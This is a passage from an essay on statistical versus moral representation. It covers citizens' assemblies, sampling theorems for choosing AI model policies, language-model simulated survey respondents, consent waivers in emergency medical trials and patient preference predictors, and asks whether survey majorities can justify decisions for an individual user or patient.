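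Finally, most people have never considered whether software should contact their relatives, but they will still choose an answer when a survey asks. A respondent who took ten seconds to answer counts the same as one who once needed such an alert. The survey may record these quick answers accurately, but they may not match what people would want after some thought. For this reason, some governments prefer to have a group of citizens meet over several weekends to discuss a question.

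### Why citizens' assemblies rarely mirror a population

Citizens' assemblies and similar bodies (minipublics) bring randomly chosen people together to hear evidence, discuss a policy and make recommendations. Spada and Peixoto (2025) support minipublics but argue in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* that advocates should stop calling them representative of the population.

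In an OECD database of these assemblies, the median number of participants is 40. If 60% of the population favours a policy, the margin of error for 40 people is about 15 points, so an assembly could begin with a majority against it. Among 343 assemblies with usable figures, the median acceptance rate for invitations was 4%. Organisers can choose from those who accept to match the population's mix of ages and incomes, but everyone they choose is still someone willing to give up weekends to discuss policy.

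Spada and Peixoto argue that stratification, which means sampling separately within each group, does not make up for small numbers, though organisers sometimes suggest it does. In their example, four characteristics with five equal categories each, such as age and income, plus gender with two, give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so even an assembly of 1,000 could not include one person from each.

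Members of an assembly influence each other, unlike survey respondents, who answer separately, so a second assembly with one more persuasive member might decide differently. To learn what the whole population would conclude after the same process, organisers would have to run many assemblies in parallel and average the results. As far as Spada and Peixoto know, nobody has done this.

Kyle Redman, who designs and runs minipublics, had already replied to an earlier version of the argument, which Spada and Peixoto made in their blog post *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations* (2023). In *How representative is it really?*, written with Spada and Peixoto, he says that his assemblies adopt a proposal only if at least 80% of members support it. Most of the population would therefore still be in favour even if the assembly overstated support by almost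 30 points. He also objects to the demand that a sample include every combination of characteristics. He argues that estimating the population's overall view doesn't require this, which is why the necessary sample size hardly grows once a population passes 20,000.

Redman is right about the combinations, because a random sample can estimate totals well even when many kinds of people are missing from it. But this defence requires a random sample, and it is hard to maintain that the sample is random when 96% of those invited don't take part. Spada and Peixoto identify a weakness in his 80% rule. If the people who would have made the best case against a proposal never came, the others may approve it almost unanimously, and the size of the majority then reflects the absence of those opponents. Redman ends by conceding that minipublics are "broadly representative – just not statistically representative".

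The public seems to care how representative a minipublic is. In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* found that involving a minipublic made a decision process seem more legitimate, but that even minor biases in its make-up substantially reduced this gain. Spada and Peixoto would rather justify assemblies by narrower achievements, such as bringing renters into planning meetings that homeowners and developers had dominated.

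### Sampling issues as well as people

No company can survey the public on each of the millions of different requests its AI model faces, so it has to generalise from the issues it asked about to other issues, and from the people it asked to everyone else. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats both as one problem. Each data point pairs an issue with one randomly chosen person's view of it. The company uses these pairs to pick a policy, meaning a set of answers to all the issues.

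When every issue is a yes-or-no matter, a policy's score on the sample is the share of pairs in which the policy matches the person's view. Its score in the population is the share of people who agree with it on each issue, averaged over all issues according to their importance. Qiu proves that the two scores will differ by no more than ε for every available policy, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of pairs is at least:

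(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here, c is a constant, and V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the available policies are. V is the largest number of issues on which the policies include every possible combination of answers. It is 100 for a company that can set 100 yes-or-no rules independently, and 1 for a company choosing between a cautious model and a bold one. Flexibility is a risk because when there are very many policies, one is likely to fit the quirks of the sample by chance.

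A company can therefore choose the policy with the most support in the sample, and its choice will be at most 2ε worse than the best available policy. This is because the sample may overstate support for the chosen policy by up to ε and understate support for the best one by up to ε. Qiu leaves the constant c unspecified, so the result shows how the sample must grow but not how many people a company needs to hire.

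The proof also requires the issues to be drawn at random, weighted by importance, which somebody has to judge. OpenAI instead chose prompts to be divisive, so the theorem doesn't establish how well lessons from them apply to everyday requests. And because the score is an average, a policy that scores 80% could disappoint a different fifth of people on each issue or the same fifth every time.

Qiu extends a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to show that, when there are three or more options and policies can combine rankings of them freely, no method of choosing from a sample can meet three desirable conditions together. The method should respect unanimous preferences, its ranking of two options should not depend on what people think of a third, and its results should converge in a certain way as the sample grows. OpenAI's participants ranked four answers at a time, so any rule for combining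 their rankings must fail at least one of these conditions, however many people take part.

### Estimating answers that nobody gave

Pollsters can estimate the views of groups they barely sampled. They use the whole sample to fit a regression, an equation that relates people's answers to their characteristics. Then they predict an answer for each type of person, including types with no respondents, and average the predictions, weighted by census counts. A sample may contain no elderly widower from Wyoming, but it has other old people, other widowers and perhaps someone else from Wyoming. The method assumes that age, widowhood and location affect his answers much as they affect other people's. This can considerably improve an estimate for a small group, but the result depends on assumptions that are often untrue or unchecked, which was also Neyman's complaint about purposive sampling.

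Some companies now use language models to answer surveys in place of people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B, the demographic details of real people and asked how each person had answered survey questions. It compared the results with those of simpler tools, including a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same details. The models reproduced overall percentages reasonably well. On individual Americans' social attitudes, they at best matched the table and did worse than a regression. On values across 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a simpler method.

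The simulated answers also exaggerated differences between groups. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Larger models were no better. A company that used such answers to learn what conservatives or young women want from an assistant would find sharp divisions between groups whose actual views overlap almost completely.

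Newer tools have mixed results. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer, against Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021. On six questions about the whole population, its errors ranged from 1.9 to 23.5 points. It predicted that 61% of people think men and women have similar abilities at work, close to the survey's 63%. But among women who described themselves as having traditional values, it predicted 20%, while the survey found 62%. Having Jev fill in the same imaginary person's answers in a different order also produced a different population.

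Other systems predict aggregate results more accurately. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports errors of about 6% on opinion surveys and 3% to 5% on a set of new questions, measured as the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated and real results to match. It also cites the best-known success with individuals, in which simulations of real people matched those people's survey answers 85% as consistently as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Researchers built those simulations from interviews with the same people, so the method doesn't help with people who were never asked anything. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that synthetic answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys for consequential decisions.

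### From a percentage to a person

Suppose the company has avoided all these errors and exactly 80% of its users would say yes to the alert. If it knows nothing else about Ines, the user it didn't survey, its best guess is that she would say yes.

The AI usually has other information about the person, which complicates the choice of figure. If Ines is 26, the relevant figure might be the 60% of under-30s who want the alert. If she once changed her number to get away from her brother, it might be 10%. All three percentages can be correct because each describes a different group she belongs to. The samples needed for the 10% figure are the hardest to collect. Hitzig and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem when their scores predicted the crowd's rankings better than those of individual participants.

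A survey that questions each person once also can't distinguish between two situations that could produce the same 80% figure. In the first, every user's answer varies, and each would say yes on four days out of five. The figure then describes Ines herself, and she might well refuse if the company asked her on a bad day. In the second, four-fifths of users would always say yes and the rest never would. Ines then has a settled view, the figure describes only the company's uncertainty about it, and asking her would reveal it.

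## Is representing a group the same as representing its members?

Suppose one of the 1,000 people who answered the alert survey is very like Ines. She is also 26, lives in the same city, doesn't get on with her brother, and said yes. Ines never asked this woman to answer for her. If the answer is wrong for Ines, she can't correct it or choose somebody else to give a better one. The woman doesn't know that Ines exists and thought she was giving her own opinion.

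A sample statistically represents a group when it resembles that group. Moral representation is having the standing to speak or decide for a person, for example because she authorised it or can hold the representative to account. A lawyer has that standing when a client hires her to settle a case. A company that defends an AI's default behaviour by calling its survey sample representative has shown at most that the sample resembles its users. It still needs to explain why that resemblance would allow anyone to decide for them.

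### Resembling someone and acting for her

In *The Concept of Representation*, Hanna Pitkin contrasts being like people with acting for them. John Adams was describing likeness when he wanted an American assembly to be an exact portrait of the people in miniature. We can learn a lot about a sitter from her portrait, but the portrait does not act for her. Pitkin also points out that people can be held responsible for what they do, but not for what they are like. The people in a survey sample are therefore not to blame if the sample turns out to be unlike the population and the estimate is wrong.

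In Pitkin's account, acting for someone means acting in her interests and being responsive to her. The representative may use his own judgement, but if he keeps going against her wishes, he owes her an explanation in terms of her interests. She also has to be capable of judging for herself, because otherwise he is looking after her rather than representing her. Pitkin thought that authorisation and accountability left something out, because they concern only how the relationship begins and ends. A representative could win an election, neglect his voters for four years and then lose the next one.

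Chasalow and Levy distinguish two reasons for wanting representatives to resemble the people they represent. Resemblance may help us learn what people think, or we may value it as a way of giving them a voice. Surveys are much better at showing what people think than at giving them a voice. When American officials began choosing farmers at random for crop statistics, a farmer couldn't refuse to be selected, though he could refuse to answer, and being in the sample gave him no power over how the government used the figures. The people OpenAI consulted about its Model Spec had similarly little power when the company overruled them.

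### Where standing might come from

Authorisation is the clearest source of standing. If Ines signs a form naming a friend to make medical decisions for her, the friend has standing because Ines gave it to her. Nobody has authorised the survey respondents in this way. The company or a computer chose them. Some supporters of citizens' assemblies believe a lottery can authorise people to govern, but that is a separate question.

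A person's standing to represent someone can also depend on being accountable. A court might appoint a guardian Ines didn't choose, but he has to justify his decisions to a judge, who can remove him. A survey respondent is usually anonymous and is done after ten minutes, so Ines can't ask her why she said yes. Ines can complain to the company or close her account, which gives her a little power over the company, but she would have that power even without the survey.

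Close relationships matter too. Many people would want their mother to decide for them in an emergency, because she knows them, cares what happens to them and will have to live with the result. But survey respondents know nothing about Ines. Her brother does have a close relationship to her, yet he may be the last person she would choose.

The strongest reason to treat survey respondents as representing other users is that they share interests. A respondent who uses the same assistant as Ines could also find that it has written to her own family, so she has a reason to think carefully about the rule. But two users can share most interests and differ on the one that matters, for example if only one of them is hiding from a relative. Even if their interests matched perfectly, which would be a reason to listen to the respondent, Ines would not have appointed her as a representative.

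Respondents may not be trying to say what should happen to other people. In *Who is willing to participate in low-risk pragmatic clinical trials without consent?*, Dal-Ré, Carcas and Carné (2017) asked 1,610 Spanish adults about a hypothetical hospital running low-risk trials of blood-pressure drugs. The hospital could ask each patient for written consent, or tell patients about the research through posters and letters and enrol them without asking. Respondents said which they would prefer as patients and which they would recommend to the hospital's ethics committee.

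About 15% gave different answers to the two questions. Of these, 123 preferred the posters for themselves but recommended written consent, and 115 did the opposite. Because the two groups nearly cancelled out, total support for the posters was about 32% on one question and 31% on the other. Someone who saw only the totals would think the questions were interchangeable. The company with the alert asked people whether its assistant may alert a user's contact, but it can't tell whether each person answered with what they would prefer for themselves or what they would recommend.

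### Research on patients who cannot be asked

In emergency research, bioethicists have had to work out what a community's opinion can justify. Between 2014 and 2017, the PAMPer trial tested whether giving plasma to badly bleeding patients in the rescue helicopter saved lives. Such patients often can't understand a consent form, their relatives are somewhere else, and treatment has to start within minutes. Doctors can treat an unconscious stranger in an emergency without asking, but research needs further justification because it is partly meant to benefit future patients and assigns treatment partly by chance.

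Since 1996 a US regulation known as 21 CFR 50.24 has allowed some of these trials to go ahead without consent. The text, in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, requires an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people, to find that several conditions hold:

- The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need a trial to find out what works.
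- The patients can't consent because of their condition, and treatment has to begin before researchers can get consent from someone legally authorised to decide for them.
- Researchers have no reasonable way to identify in advance the people likely to become eligible.
- Taking part could directly benefit the patients, earlier studies support this, and the risks are reasonable given their condition and the alternatives.
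- Researchers could not practicably run the trial if they had to get consent.

A doctor who is not otherwise taking part in the trial must agree with the IRB. Researchers must also use whatever time they have to look for the patient's legally authorised representative and, if they find one, ask for consent before enrolling the patient. If they can't find one, they try to reach another family member and ask whether he objects, though he can't give consent. As soon as possible afterwards, they tell the patient or her family what happened, and she can leave the trial at any time without penalty.

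The public has a smaller role. Researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come. Researchers must also announce the plans and risks before the trial and the results afterwards. An independent committee must monitor the data.

If the company cited this regulation as a precedent for its alert, it would struggle to meet the conditions. A hospital can't tell which motorcyclist will crash next month, but the company has an account for every user and could ask each of them at sign-up. It could also ask many users when they seem to be in danger, because they are awake and typing. The precedent fits better for people who have no account and whom the company can't identify beforehand, though most decisions that affect them are not emergencies.

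### Why a community cannot consent for a patient

According to *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires consultation with two communities: people in the area around the hospital, and people who share something, such as a medical condition, that makes them more likely to end up in the trial. The FDA wants researchers to hear from people similar to the eventual patients, partly out of respect for those patients and partly because people like them may notice problems that the IRB would miss.

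The FDA does not treat this as consent. It rejects the idea that a community's leaders could agree to a study so that researchers need not ask the individuals in it. This makes sense because the FDA counts clergy, activists, school officials and "other interested individuals" as community representatives, along with elected officials. A local priest may know a great deal about what people fear from a trial, but few of them have given him authority over their medical care. A driver from another state who crashes while passing through has not given anyone in the area that authority.

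Some communities can make decisions as a body. *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research* (Weijer and Emanuel, 2000) proposes matching the protections for a community to its characteristics. Researchers might need to consult a community and get its consent, only consult it, or provide no extra protection. A community can consent only if it has a legitimate political authority, such as a tribal government. People who will one day have a cardiac arrest have no such authority, and most of them don't know they belong to the group. Community consent adds to the protections individuals already have. If a tribal government allows researchers in, each member can still refuse to take part.

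*A qualitative study using traditional community assemblies* reports that participants in western Kenya wanted the community to have a larger role in deciding about research. Many wanted researchers to first approach a village elder, who would call a meeting where everyone could ask questions and reach agreement. Some said the community should choose its own spokesman. An elder or spokesman has a recognised role, and his neighbours can challenge him in person. A random sample of villagers might predict the village's opinion more accurately, but it would have no recognised role, and the village could not challenge it in the same way.

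American hospitals may still give consultation considerable weight. According to guidance from UT Health San Antonio, its IRB will probably approve a suitable study if the consultation shows a "positive consensus in the community". This is a reasonable standard, and it is consistent with the FDA's position as long as nobody treats meeting it as the patients' agreement.

### How many people approve

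Most researchers who need to consult a community rely at least partly on surveys. Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, collected the results that trials had sent to the FDA over two decades. They found surveys for 27 trials, with 42,448 respondents. Support varied with the question:

| Research without consent | Share approving |
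|---|---|
| In principle | 58.4% |
| For a member of the respondent's family | 68.6% |
| For the respondent | 73.0% |
| In the respondent's community | 86.5% |

Different groups answered these questions, which may explain some of the gaps. Even so, an IRB could find the public narrowly or overwhelmingly in favour depending on which question the researchers asked. The FDA has not said what level of approval is enough, or how much an IRB should rely on surveys.

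The survey respondents also differed from the patients who enrolled in the trials. Black people made up 16.7% of US respondents but 29.3% of patients enrolled at US sites where researchers recorded race. Men made up 42.9% of respondents and 65.6% of patients. Groups with more Black or male respondents tended to be less supportive, so the surveys probably made the trials look more acceptable to the eventual patients than they were. Feldman and colleagues had mostly group totals, so they couldn't check how individual Black people or men answered.

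The best recent national figures come from Sweden. *Attitudes Towards Clinical Research in Acute Illness* (Bentzer, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of adults under 80 in 2020 and 2023, using a polling company's randomly recruited panel. Of 4,154 people invited, 2,086 answered. Of these, 82% said they would definitely or probably want to take part in research if they were too ill to consent and there was no time to consult anyone. The results were similar in both years, so the pandemic doesn't seem to have distorted the first survey much. About 18% didn't say they would want to take part, including 4% who didn't know.

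Across earlier studies in several countries, Bentzer and colleagues report acceptance rates from 50% to 90%, with a few below 50%. They attribute the spread to differences in culture, wording and how risky the research seems. *The acceptability of delayed consent for prehospital emergency care research* reports a survey in South Africa's Western Cape in which about 49% of respondents would join a study without giving consent if it could help only other people in future. About 69% of the same respondents would join if their own condition was life-threatening and the study would help find a better treatment for later patients. An IRB reviewing a new trial therefore can't assume that the acceptance rate for an old one still applies.

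### Asking patients afterwards

A few researchers have surveyed people who had been enrolled without consent. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, tried to telephone everyone enrolled in the plasma trial at its Pittsburgh site, or their relatives. They interviewed 36 patients and 57 relatives, covering 70 of the 169 patients.

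Of these people, 90% were glad about the enrolment and 88% agreed with the decision to skip consent in their own or their relative's case. But none remembered hearing about the trial beforehand or knew that they could have asked for a bracelet to opt out, although researchers had used radio, newspapers, flyers, online videos and a telephone survey to reach the public. When Campwala and colleagues described the bracelet, eight people (8.6%) said they would have used it.

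The interviewers then explained that plasma had reduced deaths by 9.8 percentage points, and agreement with skipping consent rose from 88% to 95%. When they asked people to imagine that the trial had found no benefit or had gone badly, agreement fell to 80%. Because approval afterwards depends on the result, it is a poor substitute for consent. The helicopter crews had to act before anyone knew the result, so gratitude for a good result can't justify enrolling anyone.

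Those who died can't say whether they minded, and only about a quarter of the living patients with working contact details gave an interview. People who were angry may have been less willing to talk to the hospital again. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, a follow-up to a trial of a cardiac arrest treatment, got replies to 32 of its 38 questionnaires and found 81% in favour of enrolling patients without prior consent. But most people sent a questionnaire had already agreed to follow-up research.

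### Relatives who guess badly

If representation depended only on accuracy, relatives would have a weak claim to decide for patients. Pfeilsticker, Siqueri and colleagues (2020), in *Intensive care unit patients' opinion on enrollment in clinical research*, questioned 208 patients in two São Paulo hospitals who were alert enough to answer, along with the relative or other person representing each of them. They found that 73.6% of the patients were willing to join a scientific study, while 87% of the representatives would have authorised it.

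These totals look fairly close, but the answers within each pair barely matched. The researchers measured this with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa here was 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero. If we treat every answer as yes or no, randomly matched patients and representatives would agree about 67% of the time, because most people in both groups say yes. A kappa of 0.11 would then mean that the real pairs agreed about 71% of the time. Someone who had never met the patients could have done slightly better by guessing yes for all of them.

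Patients still seem to want their relatives to decide. Among São Paulo patients willing to join a study, 70% would trust a relative with the decision, although about two-thirds would also carry on with a study their representative opposed. In Sweden, 81% said a partner, child, parent or sibling would best represent their wishes about research, and fewer than 1% chose an official such as a lawyer. Swedish law nevertheless requires a court to appoint the representative, which takes far too long in an emergency.

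People may overestimate how well their families know them. But a person can also want her husband to decide because he is her husband, just as she might want him at her bedside even if he can't nurse her. Guessing her wishes more accurately doesn't entitle a stranger with better statistics to take his place. The Swedish figures can't show, however, that any particular patient would choose her family.

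### What surveys do well, and whom they can still wrong

Surveys are valuable because they reach people whom meetings and spokespeople miss. Future victims of car crashes, for example, have no spokesperson. People who attend a public meeting about a medical trial are likely to be unusually interested in medicine or unusually suspicious of it. A shy person may not want to contradict her pastor in front of the neighbours, but she can say no to a stranger on the telephone.

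The surveys that Feldman and colleagues collected give this some support. When researchers dialled random telephone numbers, 21% of respondents rejected being enrolled themselves, compared with 12% of people surveyed at places such as community meetings and fairs. An IRB that relied only on the surveys at meetings and fairs would have underestimated the opposition. However, the telephone surveys reached an even smaller proportion of Black people. They also found more support for the general principle of research without consent, so surveys at meetings don't always overstate approval.

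Conversation has advantages over a poll. Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*, describe a stroke study in which researchers showed former patients the leaflet meant for participants. The former patients worried that it might make participants think their usual care was inferior, which could hold back their recovery, so the researchers rewrote it until the former patients were satisfied. In another trial, some clinics gave longer dialysis sessions, and the researchers had to stop early largely because patients didn't want to sit there longer than others at the same clinic. Talking to patients first might have revealed this. Largent and colleagues also think researchers will design more defensible studies if they know they must explain them to the people affected. Having to explain a study provides a little accountability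 that a questionnaire can't.

A popular practice may still wrong the person it is done to, however well researchers consult. Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse plasma on religious grounds. Suppose a helicopter crew gives plasma, as part of a trial, to an unconscious Witness who has no bracelet stating that she refuses it. She later learns that nine out of ten other patients were glad to be in the trial. She has no reason to find this comforting, because her complaint is that somebody did to her what she would have refused.

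A defender of the trial can reply that she hadn't refused, that the crew had no way of asking, and that she might have died if they had left her out. These are strong reasons, but none of them depends on how many people approved. If she had been awake and said no, the crew could not have enrolled her even if 99% of those surveyed had approved. The danger, the possible benefit and the impossibility of asking therefore provide most of the justification. The survey adds some support because it can reassure an IRB that people like the patients find the risks reasonable.

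A survey may count for more when most respondents object than when most approve. If most people at risk of cardiac arrest objected to a trial, researchers would have good reason to redesign or abandon it, because they would expect to enrol many patients against their wishes. High approval removes that reason, but the researchers still have to justify enrolling each patient who couldn't be asked, including the few who would have said no.

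## Can statistics about similar people say what one patient would want?

An ethics committee can use a survey to learn how people feel about an emergency trial, but nobody uses those surveys to work out what a particular patient would want. Some bioethicists have proposed doing something very similar for other medical decisions, using what they call a patient preference predictor. Their proposal is the most developed attempt to defend step 2 of the company's argument, which infers the wishes of one person who wasn't surveyed from a population's answers.

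Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when an important one comes up. Doctors should then follow what the patient decided earlier, ideally in an advance directive, a document with instructions for this situation. If there are no instructions, they should use substituted judgement, making the decision the patient would have made. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, they should do what is best for her.

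*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgement into a factual question (what the patient would have decided) and a moral claim (that doctors ought to act on the answer). These correspond to steps 2 and 3. A predictor could help only with the factual question.

### How well relatives guess

When a patient can't say what she would want, a relative usually answers for her, acting as her surrogate. To test how accurately relatives do this, researchers ask someone who is still well to imagine a scenario, such as a stroke that leaves her in a coma, and to say whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if it stopped. They separately ask her relative to guess her answer.

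Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report that relatives correctly guessed what patients would want about 68% of the time, across 16 studies with 2,595 pairs. Most questions had two possible answers, so chance alone would give about 50%. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those the law would assign. More recent figures are similar. In the studies listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median accuracy was 71%, and the middle half of results ranged from 64% to 75%.

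Shalowitz and colleagues found that discussing a patient's wishes beforehand didn't help relatives guess them, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites later research that points the same way. But the dementia review includes two small studies in which relatives who had heard the patient discuss her wishes guessed better.

Shalowitz and colleagues then compared relatives with a very crude rule based on American opinion polls. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she doesn't want it otherwise. It uses no other information about her. On the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures probably overstate their general accuracy, because these scenarios were easier than most.

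As in the São Paulo hospitals, a stranger can be right about most patients by guessing the majority's answer for everyone. If 80 out of 100 patients want a treatment, a doctor who guesses yes for all of them is right 80% of the time but wrong about everyone who would refuse. If relatives guess correctly for 60 of the 80 who want it and 14 of the 20 who don't, they are right only 74% of the time, but most of the patients who would refuse get what they want. Likewise, the guess that the company with the emergency alert makes about its users is more accurate than most relatives' guesses, but it is wrong about all 10 million objectors.

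### From a survey to a prediction

A predictor that accounted for differences between patients might identify some of those who would refuse. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed building one in three stages.

Researchers would begin with a representative survey of adults in a region such as the United States. Most of its 110 to 130 questions would cover the respondent's age, education, religion, health, mood, experience of hospitals and valued activities. Others would cover her general aims, such as living longer or avoiding pain, and her views on particular treatment scenarios. Whether people would accept a treatment such as gallbladder surgery depends on what life would be like afterwards, so Rid and Wendler wanted each scenario to describe how impaired the patient already was, how burdensome the treatment would be, what might result,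 how likely that was and how long it would last.

The researchers would next fit a statistical model relating people's characteristics to their choices. Doctors would then enter an actual patient's details. Rid and Wendler's example is a college-educated 57-year-old woman who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. The model would use similar people's answers about similar situations to estimate what she would want. Doctors would use it only when both her wishes and the medically best treatment for her were unclear.

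The output would be a probability, so somebody has to decide how high is high enough. If p is the probability that the patient wants the treatment, treating her risks imposing something she would refuse, with probability 1 − p. Withholding it risks denying her something she wants, with probability p. Treating her has the lower expected harm when:

p > h / (h + w)

Here h is the harm of treating someone who would refuse, and w is the harm of withholding treatment from someone who wants it. If the two are equal, any probability above 50% is enough. If unwanted treatment is four times as bad, it has to be above 80%. By this reasoning, 80% support for the emergency alert is too low if an unwanted alert is more than four times as bad as a missing one. The company can't tell whether it is, because it only asked for a yes or a no. In Rid and Wendler's survey, people would at least report how strongly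 they felt.

### Who would have the last word

Hospitals could use the prediction in four ways:

- Doctors ask the relatives whether they would like to see it.
- Doctors show it to the relatives as a matter of routine.
- Doctors follow it unless the relatives object.
- Doctors follow it even if the relatives object.

Relatives who receive the prediction as advice still make the decision. If doctors follow the prediction by default, a family too distressed to argue in effect leaves the decision to the model.

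The main evidence on what patients think comes from a survey of 1,169 people at an American hospital. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the debate, report that about 79% would want a predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide. Most of these people wanted it as advice:

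| What respondents wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| Give the prediction to my family | 54% |
| Follow it unless my family objects | 18% |
| Follow it even if my family objects | 7% |
| Do not use it | 15% |

People in Germany and Switzerland seemed far less keen. Frey, Herzog and Hertwig (2018), in *Deciding on behalf of others*, asked 2,010 people to rate six ways of deciding for an incapacitated patient, on a scale from 1 to 10. A surrogate chosen by the patient and a family discussion each had a median rating of 9.3. The median was 3.0 for doing what most patients in a similar situation would choose, and 2.6 for leaving the decision to a doctor.

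The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. The American respondents could choose to have the prediction and still leave the decision to their family, while the German and Swiss respondents were rating the majority's choice as a way of making the decision. Only 7% of the American respondents wanted a prediction that their relatives couldn't overrule. Frey and colleagues add that the American questions may have implied that the predictor would improve accuracy, which nobody had shown, and that this could have inflated support.

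In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else liked the idea of a predictor, but they thought surrogates should decide how to use it. Some worried that hospitals would use it to refuse expensive care.

The predictor is popular, but about one respondent in seven didn't want it. An unconscious man who has never heard of it can't say whether he would want it. His doctors could use the survey to estimate the chance that he wouldn't, but they would then be inferring his wishes from other people's answers, which he might object to.

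### The blue bus

A philosophical objection to the predictor comes from the law of evidence. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, describes a standard puzzle in which a blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in town, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. The Blue Bus Company is still much more likely to be responsible, and a civil court only has to find that a claim is more likely true than not. Yet most American courts would not hold the company liable on the statistics alone and would want evidence about this particular bus.

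Sharadin imagines a medical equivalent, though he stresses that nobody advocates it. You have written an advance directive refusing a certain kind of care. After an accident, the hospital gives you that care anyway, because 99.94% of people like you prefer it and people are sometimes wrong about their own preferences. You seem to have a serious complaint, even if the statistics are a better guide to your preferences than your directive is.

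Sharadin considers the objection that the hospital insults your autonomy by treating your preferences as the product of your age, sex and education, when you formed them for your own reasons, but is more tempted by the view that the insult is only apparent. A dinner guest who knows that public radio listeners tend to prefer wine to ale might bring wine for a host who listens to it. If he explained himself badly, she might think he was calling her taste a by-product of her listening habits, but he was only trying to bring something she would like. Sharadin concludes only that anyone who thinks naked statistics are a serious problem in court should also worry about them in hospital.

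Defenders of the predictor reply that a prediction needn't identify causes. Being born in the Midwest might help predict that someone will refuse aggressive treatment without being her reason for refusing it. They add that doctors can also consider what the family knows, so the statistics needn't be the only evidence unless doctors follow the prediction over the family's objections.

Their most persuasive reply is that doctors may have no presumption for the statistics to overcome. A court presumes that the bus company isn't liable, and it needs good evidence to abandon that presumption. But if a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease gets pneumonia and needs a ventilator to survive, neither using the ventilator nor withholding it is clearly the default. When nothing else is known about her wishes, the prediction doesn't override anything. It is therefore easiest to defend for patients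 who have no friends or relatives, although in those cases the evidence is also closest to purely statistical.

This reply seems right for those patients, and it also helps to explain what is wrong in Sharadin's case, where the patient had already decided. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who signs a directive is making a decision, just as she would by refusing the treatment in person. The hospital wrongs her by setting that decision aside, even if it predicted her preference correctly.

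### Reasons, traits and weights

Some critics say that respecting a patient means deciding for reasons she would accept. An elderly, observant Catholic may think that her religion bears on how she should die but that her age doesn't. A predictor would use both if both improved its accuracy.

The predictor's defenders answer that it uses the patient's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a judgement about what ought to matter to her. Only the treatment becomes part of her life, not the reasoning her surrogate used to choose it. They imagine a game show on which your spouse wins a million dollars by correctly guessing your treatment preferences. You would surely want your spouse to use any clue that worked, even one you would never consider a reason for choosing a treatment.

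The game show is an easy case because only correct answers win the prize. In hospital, some people also care how others reach the decision. The defenders accept this. In another of their examples, a patient has asked that nobody consider her birthplace, but including it would raise the chance of a correct prediction from 55% to 75%. They admit that her surrogate faces a dilemma, and that a patient's opposition to the predictor is a reason not to use it on her.

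Designers would also have to choose which traits to include. *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (Sharadin, 2019) discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old black man who is dying of cancer, can't communicate and has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and wonders whether to conclude that Mr T would want a feeding tube and a breathing tube.

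Sharadin would exclude some information even if it improved the predictions. For example, victims of domestic abuse might be less likely to want pain relief because they have come to believe their suffering matters less, and doctors shouldn't act on a preference that rests on that belief. He would also exclude trivia, since it would be strange to let a man die partly because he preferred basketball to American football, however well that predicted his wishes.

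Race is a harder case than either of these. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this partly to cultural differences and partly to historical mistrust. If Mr T would want the tubes because he values every week of life, the statistic is fair evidence of his wishes. If patients like him ask for every treatment because they expect doctors to give up on them too soon, the hospital might do better to earn their trust. A model trained on the orders alone can't distinguish these explanations.

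Sharadin also sees a problem in deciding how much weight to give each trait. He doubts that any data could show that ethnicity should always count a third as much as religion. This is a smaller problem than he suggests, because a regression can estimate the weights that best predict people's answers, and they needn't be the same for everyone. But two models can be equally accurate overall and still make different predictions about Mr T.

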